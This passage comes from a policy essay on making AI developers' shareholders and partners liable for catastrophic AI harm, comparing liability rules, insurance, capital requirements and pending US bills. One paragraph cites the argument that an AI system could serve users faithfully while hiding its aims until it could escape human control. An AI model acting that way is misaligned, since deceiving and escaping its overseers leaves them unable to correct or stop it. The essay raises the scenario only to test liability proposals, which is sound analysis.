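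| | Award after a near miss | Average payment with limited liability | Average payment if shareholders cover the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | $800bn | $50bn | $200bn |
| With the precaution | $320bn | $50bn | $80bn |
| Saving | $480bn | $0 | $120bn |

With limited liability, either award would bankrupt the developer, so the near-miss rule would give it no extra reason to buy the precaution. If shareholders paid whatever the developer could not, the precaution would save the owners $120bn, the same amount it saves society. Even if victims could collect only half of what shareholders owed, it would save the owners $60bn.

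Combining the two proposals also avoids much of the problem of disappearing wealth. Nobody could collect the $20tn that an actual catastrophe would cost, but after a near miss, courts still work and stock markets have not collapsed. If the developer had the same shareholders as Anthropic, Amazon would owe about $88bn of the $800bn award and could probably pay its share.

Punitive damages face serious legal obstacles. American courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. In Weil's clinical trial example, they are 200 times the ordinary damages. He argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, but neither could simply override the constitutional limits. A shareholder liability statute would also have to cover punitive damages expressly, because judges might hesitate to punish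 passive investors for the developer's conduct.

The jury would have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. Weil replies that juries only need to be right on average, and that regulators must make similar estimates with less evidence. The argument about averages is weaker when the sums are this large. In the example above, a jury that estimated the risk at 0.5% instead of 1% would reduce the award by $400bn, and investors might focus more on the uncertainty of the award than on the safety of the model.

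Another problem is that a dangerous system may not cause a smaller accident before a catastrophe. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his proposal fails if such an accident is unlikely. In an article in Noema, Weil writes that a system that understood its situation could serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Near-miss damages would work better for dangers that appear early, such as careless deception, than for a system that hides its aims and waits.

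Developers could also prevent the small accidents that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts this objection and answers that juries should weigh heavily how closely the small accident was linked to the catastrophe. This would help if the jury understood the link, but developers could still hide near misses. An $800bn award would give them a strong reason to do so, and shareholders who expected to pay $600bn of it would have little reason to object.

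### Tort law as a supplement to regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should have an important but secondary role, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. One of their reasons is the judgment-proof problem, which investor liability would reduce considerably. Investor liability would do much less about their other objections: victims may be unable to prove what caused their injuries, cases can take years or decades, and some harms, such as interference in elections, rarely lead to a successful claim.

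Ramakrishnan has since become more sceptical of relying on liability. In September 2024 he wrote that detailed safety rules might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought such abilities were appearing, and that independent experts or officials needed legal power to check developers' safety work before anyone was hurt. His concern about secrecy is the best reason for these checks. Society depends on developers to discover what their models can do, and the threat of an enormous judgment could discourage them from finding out.

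An economic model by Chen et al. supports part of his position. In the model, making developers pay damages greater than the harm from ordinary accidents can benefit society, even if it slows research. But when developers can do research aimed specifically at extreme risks, no liability rule produces the best result, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

Weil still wants liability to be the main tool. He argues that because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, a regulator cannot write the right rules, while a developer that expects to pay for its risks has a reason to look for better methods. This is a good argument for keeping liability alongside regulation, but a weaker one against requiring tests, because investors and juries would need the results too.

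## Costs of investor liability and the alternatives

Making investors liable would raise AI developers' cost of capital. It would also change who owns these companies and what shareholders demand in return for investing. Some of this would be a new cost to society, but part of it would only shift a cost that victims and taxpayers bear today.

### Dearer capital and cancelled projects

In the main example, a developer worth $200bn has a 1% chance of leaving $800bn of damages unpaid. If it ran that risk every year, pro rata liability would cost its shareholders an average of $8bn a year, and they would want about four percentage points more in annual return. If the developer were worth $1.5tn but had the same money available to claimants, they would want about half a point more. Risk-averse investors would want more in both cases.

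Victims and governments already bear the $8bn risk, so most of this extra return is not a new cost. The new costs are the lawyers, trustees and insurers needed to run the system, and the good projects that nervous investors would turn down. Verstein (2024) explains in *Incorporating Responsibility* that someone with all her money in one company wants it to avoid bankruptcy above all else, while diversified investors let managers take worthwhile gambles, such as those Apple once had to take. Pro rata liability keeps much of this benefit of diversification.

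A harder objection to unlimited liability is that developers capture only part of the benefit they create. Suppose a new model would bring society $20bn in benefits, $5bn of which would go to its developer, but had a 1% chance of causing $1tn in harm. The expected harm is $10bn, which leaves society an expected net gain of $10bn. With limited liability, the developer expects to pay $2bn in damages and releases the model. If its owners were liable for all the harm, they would expect to lose $5bn and would cancel it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives AI's potential benefits to others as one reason to keep developers' insurance premiums affordable.

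The objection is sound, but limited liability is a poor way to subsidize those benefits. A laboratory that designs vaccines and has almost no chance of causing a disaster gains almost nothing from it, while a developer that takes a 1% risk of causing $1tn in harm gains $8bn. Grants or prizes could reward useful work without giving more money to developers that take greater risks.

### Foreign owners, pension funds and moves abroad

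Grundfest warned that risky shares would move to investors beyond the reach of US courts. Some of those investors might be foreign governments that want access to the technology as well as a profit. If private investors withdrew altogether, the US government might fund a developer, making it both owner and regulator. Neither outcome seems likely at the largest developers, where the potential liability is small relative to the company's value. Small developers are more exposed, but the government can already block foreign purchases on national security grounds.

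Ordinary savers would pay through their pension funds. Consider a fund with $500bn in assets that owns 0.5% of a developer worth $1.5tn. After the accident in the example, the fund would lose its $7.5bn stake, as it would today, and owe another $4bn. A member with $100,000 in the fund would lose $1,500 from the fall in the shares and $800 from the added liability, which would be unpleasant but not ruinous. If the accident caused $20tn of harm, however, the fund would owe $99bn, about a fifth of its assets.

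Exempting pension funds from liability would protect their members, but it would also give the funds an advantage over other investors in owning the most dangerous companies. Exempting individuals with small direct holdings would reduce victims' compensation much less, because those people own so little of the leading developers.

Moving abroad would not help a developer much under a law like the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which applies wherever the developer is based if a resident of the state suffers the harm or people there can use the model. A shareholder rule could work similarly, making an American fund owe as much on shares in a Canadian developer as on shares in a Delaware one. To escape the rule, the developer would have to replace its American shareholders as well as move. The rule would still favour foreign developers whose shareholders are already foreign. If a careful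 American company lost business to one of them, American victims could have less protection than they have now.

### Why cloud partners might stop asking questions

Controller liability and direct liability both depend on an investor's conduct, so an investor can sometimes reduce its exposure by doing less. Suppose a cloud company owns 15% of the $200bn developer and can negotiate a right to review the developer's safety tests. The review would cut the risk of the $1tn accident from 1% to 0.8%. But if the company had this right, there would be a one in five chance that a court would later call it a controller and hold it liable for the whole $800bn.

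| Cloud company's expected liability | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| Controller liability | $0 | $1.28bn |
| Pro rata liability | $1.2bn | $0.96bn |

The review would save society $2bn on average. It would also protect the cloud company's own $30bn stake, but that protection is worth only $60m to the company. Under controller liability, the company would therefore refuse the right even if the review cost nothing. Under pro rata liability, it would pay up to $300m to carry out the review.

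A partner that stays out of safety decisions can still encourage risk. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, points out that shareholders can invest in riskier companies and tie managers' pay to the share price. Managers work out what the shareholders want, and the shareholders avoid liability for decisions they never formally made. A cloud company could likewise sell a developer more computing power every year without asking what its models can do.

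The Future of Life Institute's bill could discourage cloud companies from helping developers with safety. It expressly exempts cloud providers, but only if they do not "direct or materially shape" a model's design, training, fine-tuning, evaluation or release. A cloud company that helped write better safety tests might be shaping the evaluation. Victims would still have to prove that the company counted as a developer, but a cautious lawyer could easily advise it not to help.

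A legislature could remove most of the problem by declaring that testing a model, reporting a danger or delaying a release is never evidence of control. This protection should not cover a partner that finds a specific danger and keeps hosting the model.

### Why exposed investors might demand control

Pro rata liability has the opposite problem, because it gives investors a reason to seek more control. If a developer with the same shareholders as Anthropic had an accident, Amazon would owe $117bn, although it has no general vote at Anthropic. It would reasonably ask for votes, board seats or a veto over releases.

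Some of this would improve safety, because Amazon could afford to examine the models properly. But investors would take some of their extra power from bodies that exist to protect a developer's mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of the seven directors. If the board added one seat each for Amazon and Google, the trust would choose four of nine and lose its majority.

An investor's financial interest in safety is narrower than the trust's interest. Liability gives an investor no reason to care about harm beyond what victims could collect. Amazon and Google also earn more from computing contracts when Anthropic trains larger models. Their directors might insist on thorough tests before a release but oppose a long pause in training.

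How much this matters depends on how well the present arrangements work. Investors with votes might sometimes help Anthropic's trust restrain the founders and employees, who can apparently overrule it. The OpenAI Foundation would owe about $181bn after the accident in the example, which would give it a strong reason to supervise OpenAI closely. But money it had set aside for charity would go to the victims.

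One compromise would let large investors delay a release for a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, while outside testers examined the model. The trust and the Foundation would keep their power to choose directors. If the legislature also adopted controller liability, it would need to protect investors from that liability when they delayed a release, or none of them would want the power to do so.

### Whether the rule could cover money already invested

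People have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI developers on the understanding that they could lose only what they put in. The US Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws outright, but its limits on retroactive civil liability are looser and come mainly from the guarantee of due process and the rule against taking property without compensation.

Two Supreme Court cases about coal mining show roughly where those limits lie. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Court allowed Congress to make mine operators pay black lung benefits to miners who had left the industry before the law existed. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it stopped the government from charging a company that had given up mining in the 1960s for retired miners' health care. Four of the five justices in the majority thought the charge was an unconstitutional taking of the company's property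 and the fifth thought it violated due process, so the decision is hard to apply to other laws.

A shareholder liability rule that covered only conduct and accidents after it took effect would probably be constitutional, even for people who already owned shares, since they could sell during the two-year delay that Hansmann and Kraakman proposed. Employees whose contracts stopped them from selling would have a stronger objection, as would shareholders held liable for a model that the developer had released before the law passed and could not recall. Holding shareholders liable for an accident that had already happened would be easiest to challenge.

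A state law would also face the Contracts Clause, which limits states' power to weaken existing contracts. The Supreme Court treated a corporate charter as a contract in 1819, but states have since commonly reserved the right to change the charters they grant. That right is less useful to a state that wants to make shareholders of a company chartered elsewhere pay, which is another reason to prefer a federal statute.

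### What the present rule costs

Limited liability has costs too. The largest estimate of the harm that businesses leave others to bear, in Simkovic's article, is about $4.3tn a year in 2017 dollars, more than 20% of the US economy at the time.

The figure originally came from an accountant, Ralph Estes. In the mid-1990s, he combined his own research with published estimates of the costs that business imposes on workers, customers, communities and the nation, and reached a total of $2.618tn in 1994 dollars. Simkovic adjusted this only for inflation. The largest items were $1.2tn for price-fixing, monopolies and deceptive advertising, $274.7bn for deaths from workplace cancer, and $225.9bn for illness caused by air pollution.

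Simkovic acknowledges that the underlying studies used different methods and that counting monopoly pricing stretches the idea of harm to outsiders. Without the $1.2tn, the total would be about $2.3tn in 2017 dollars. He also cites a narrower estimate from 1999, which is $897bn after adjusting for inflation. But its largest item is the same $274.7bn for workplace cancer, so it is not an independent check.

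It is much less clear how much of this harm is related to limited liability. Estes counted every kind of business, including those whose owners are personally liable. A well-funded power station can also pollute legally, and its neighbours would receive nothing from its shareholders under any of the rules discussed here. Simkovic replies that limited liability matters long before a company goes bankrupt. Victims may accept less, or never sue, because a large judgment would only ruin the company. Owners can also sell the company's assets, share out the money and dissolve the company before anyone makes a claim. Both happen, but nobody has measured how much of the $4.3tn they explain.

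The estimate is therefore decent evidence that businesses do a great deal of uncompensated harm, but it is a poor guide to how much investor liability would save. For an AI developer, the relevant amount is the excess damages multiplied by their probability. In the example that is $8bn a year, a figure that depends on the assumed 1% annual risk.

### Arguments for keeping limited liability

In *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, Schley (2020) calls limited liability "a phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. He thinks insurers, lenders and directors already make companies keep enough money to pay claims.

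Examples of victims are easy to find. The Johns-Manville trust ran out of money with most of its asbestos claims unsettled. Verstein's example is Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin and paid its owners about $11bn before it went bankrupt. Under the plan courts were considering when he wrote, the owners would have given up around $6bn.

Lenders are also weak protectors of the public, because a lender can lose no more than its loan. Simkovic notes that lenders have no financial reason to distinguish an accident that only destroys the company from one that also does massive harm to outsiders. He would therefore extend pro rata liability to lenders and holders of warrants. Each would owe a share based on the value of their investment and how long they held it during the conduct that caused the harm. Someone who owned 10% of the company's total value for a fifth of that time would owe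 2% of the excess damages.

This would make the pension fund in the earlier example liable, since it owned shares while the developer trained a dangerous model, even though it sold them before the release. It would also make borrowing more expensive, and in Spier's model, liability for lenders can weaken a company's incentive to take care.

Schley's legal argument is stronger than his factual one. Tort law imposes strict liability on people who carry out unusually dangerous activities. He argues that the relevant activity here is deciding how much money the company keeps to pay its debts, which is the job of directors and officers. He concludes that shareholders should be liable only if they control that decision and make it carelessly, which he thinks is roughly when courts pierce the veil.

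This is a reasonable objection to treating an index fund as a wrongdoer. But pro rata liability does not require shareholders to be at fault, just as they can lose their shares without being at fault. Schley's reasoning also supports more liability for controllers than courts impose today, since piercing the veil usually requires proof of abuse, not just carelessness.

Limited liability can also be defended as a useful subsidy. In *How to Count AIs*, Simon Goldstein, Peter Salib and Yonathan Arbel suggest that it encourages people to start businesses. They would offer it to the owners of "A-corps", a new kind of company run by AI agents. Each A-corp would have registered human owners, so victims could trace an agent's actions to a person. Limited liability would give people a reason to use this form instead of releasing anonymous agents. The owners could still lose their investment, and courts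 could pierce the veil if that investment was too small.

The benefit of the subsidy would therefore be knowing who is responsible for an AI agent. That benefit would be much smaller at Anthropic, which is already known as the maker of Claude. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would accept unlimited liability even for A-corps if experience showed a need for it.

### Compulsory insurance, minimum capital and a fee

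Compulsory insurance would pay victims without anyone having to pursue shareholders. Its main weakness is that it would cover too little, since the $20bn limit that Trout estimated in 2025 is only 2.5% of the excess damages in the example.

Insurance could still improve safety, because it turns a distant and uncertain loss into a premium that the developer pays every year. This is useful in an industry whose most successful founders may be those who most underestimate the risk. But an insured developer has less to lose from an accident, so the insurer has to check the developer's safety work well enough to outweigh that effect. Trout thinks insurers would do this badly under a broad requirement for ordinary cover. He would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a single mutual insurer that they owned together, and would bar each of them from setting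 up its own insurer.

He bases much of this on nuclear power. American nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to inspect plants, and the industry's own safety body inspects them too. When one utility's managers ignored warnings, the safety body took those warnings to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Few shareholders could supervise a company that closely. However, nuclear engineers know much more about how reactors fail than anyone yet knows about how advanced AI systems fail.

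A minimum capital rule would be simpler to enforce, since a regulator only has to check that the developer has the money. But few developers could set aside the $500bn that would make the $3bn precaution worth buying, and Simkovic warns that minimum asset requirements reduce competition.

His own proposal is to charge companies a fee for limited liability, which they could avoid by accepting unlimited liability. The companies that paid would tend to be those that knew their business was dangerous. If most companies in an industry paid, the government would learn that the industry was risky, raise its fee and consider regulating it.

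This works best in an industry with many companies, because none of them expects its own choice to affect the next fee. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so each would know that the government was watching its decision. The fee could still raise money for victims, but the government would learn much less about the danger.

### Making other developers pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when one frontier developer causes a catastrophe, the others pay the excess damages. Each would owe a share based on its own riskiness, as measured by factors such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. American states have a similar system for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers pay into a fund if one fails.

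In the main example, the $3bn precaution would save the developer only $1.2bn but the other developers $4.8bn. The other developers would gain by paying the $1.8bn shortfall, or by pressing the developer to take the precaution. They also understand the technology better than most investors do. Friedman expects them to share safety tools and agree on outside audits, and suggests an antitrust exemption so they could do so legally.

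Collection would be easy because there would be few debtors, and some, such as Alphabet and Meta, are very rich. But if four developers split the $800bn equally, each would owe $200bn. That would take most of Anthropic's cash even if it had done nothing wrong, and a smaller developer would go bankrupt. Friedman's suggested measures also reflect a developer's size more than its carelessness. Two developers with equal computing power and revenue would owe similar amounts even if only one of them tested its models properly.

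Friedman would normally make the developer at fault spend everything it had before the others paid. He would consider an exception for a developer close to a major safety breakthrough, but this would be risky because every developer in trouble would claim to be close to one.

### A cap on liability, as in nuclear power

Trout's 2024 paper proposes making AI developers strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The proposal would cap that liability, require insurance, and make the liability exclusive, meaning victims could claim only from the developer. The nuclear industry has a similar system. A cap makes the risk insurable, and exclusive liability reduces lawsuits and stops one accident from producing claims on many companies' policies. Trout envisages government support for losses that nobody can insure.

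He argues that a cap well above what the developer could otherwise pay would be an improvement. He also thinks that raising it much beyond about $200bn would only make developers do less, without making them more careful.

Those two claims were more consistent in 2024 than they are now. Anthropic had nearly $250bn after its listing, so a $200bn cap could leave it liable for less than it is now. $200bn is also not an obvious limit to useful precautions, since the precaution in the example requires $500bn at stake. Doing less would be the right response to a project whose expected harm exceeds its benefits.

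Exclusive liability also conflicts with investor liability. In a case like Megan Garcia's, it would have blocked the claims against Google, however much Google had contributed to the product. Lawmakers could combine shareholder liability with insurance, capital rules or Friedman's proposal, but not with Trout's version of the nuclear model.

### Making the state of incorporation pay

Verstein proposes keeping shareholders' limited liability but making the state that chartered a company compensate victims when the company cannot. States now earn money by selling charters that limit what victims can collect, and bear none of the cost. Delaware makes about $2bn a year from incorporating companies. If it also had to pay victims those companies could not compensate, it might raise its fees, require insurance or risk audits, or make shareholders contribute. Space law provides a precedent, since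 a country that launches an object must pay for the damage if it falls to earth, even if a private company owns it.

Making the chartering state liable is attractive for gas stations and taxi companies. Verstein calculates that a $1bn bill would cost Delaware about $1,000 per resident, roughly half of what it earned per resident from charters in 2022. But an $800bn bill would cost about $785,000 per resident, or 400 years of that income. To cover a 1% annual risk of such a bill, Delaware would need to charge the developer $8bn a year, four times what it now collects from all its companies. The developer would probably move to a state that underestimated the risk.

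| Approach | Who pays the $800bn | Effect on the developer's care | Ease of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata shareholder liability | Shareholders, as far as courts can collect | Strong if large shareholders have influence | Hard, with many people to bill |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, up to about $20bn today | Depends on premiums and inspections | Fairly easy |
| Minimum capital | The developer, up to the required amount | Strong up to that amount | Easy to check but hard to meet |
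| Shared liability (Friedman) | Other frontier developers | Indirect, through pressure from rivals | Fairly easy if they stay solvent |
| Capped liability (Trout) | Nobody above the cap, unless the government helps | Comes mainly from the insurer | Easy, with one defendant |
| State liability (Verstein) | The state of incorporation | Depends on the state's fees and rules | Easy until the state runs out of money |

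Pro rata liability reaches the most private money not already at risk, but it is the hardest to enforce. A pooled insurance scheme with good inspectors might do more to improve everyday safety, while shareholders' money would matter for accidents too large for the pool to cover.

### How far current bills reach

American lawmakers are moving towards more regulation of AI developers and somewhat more liability, but none of the main proposals would make passive shareholders liable. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, from July 2026, goes furthest. It covers anyone who controls a developer through day-to-day managerial authority over building, testing or releasing its models. That could include a parent company that runs its own laboratory, and perhaps Musk personally if he directs such decisions at SpaceX. The bill excludes lenders and board members without that authority. A cloud partner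 that qualified for the bill's exemption could still face an ordinary negligence claim.

The bill extends liability further among the companies that built a model than among those companies' owners. If a developer adapted another frontier developer's model and caused a catastrophe, victims could usually collect the full amount from either developer.

To stop developers from passing liability to their customers, the bill cancels any contract that requires someone who is not a frontier developer to reimburse a developer for these claims. Read literally, this clause would also cancel the developer's liability insurance, so it needs redrafting before any state adopts it.

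In Congress, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stricter rules, which would leave room for a state law on investors. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Both proposals would help victims win in court, which they must do before any shareholder could owe them anything.

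Illinois lawmakers had a liability bill, SB 3444, before them in 2026, but in May they passed a different AI measure, SB 315. It requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, also requires large developers to write plans for reducing risk (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The audits could give investors better information about the developers they own, but so far the law gives most of those investors little financial reason to read them.
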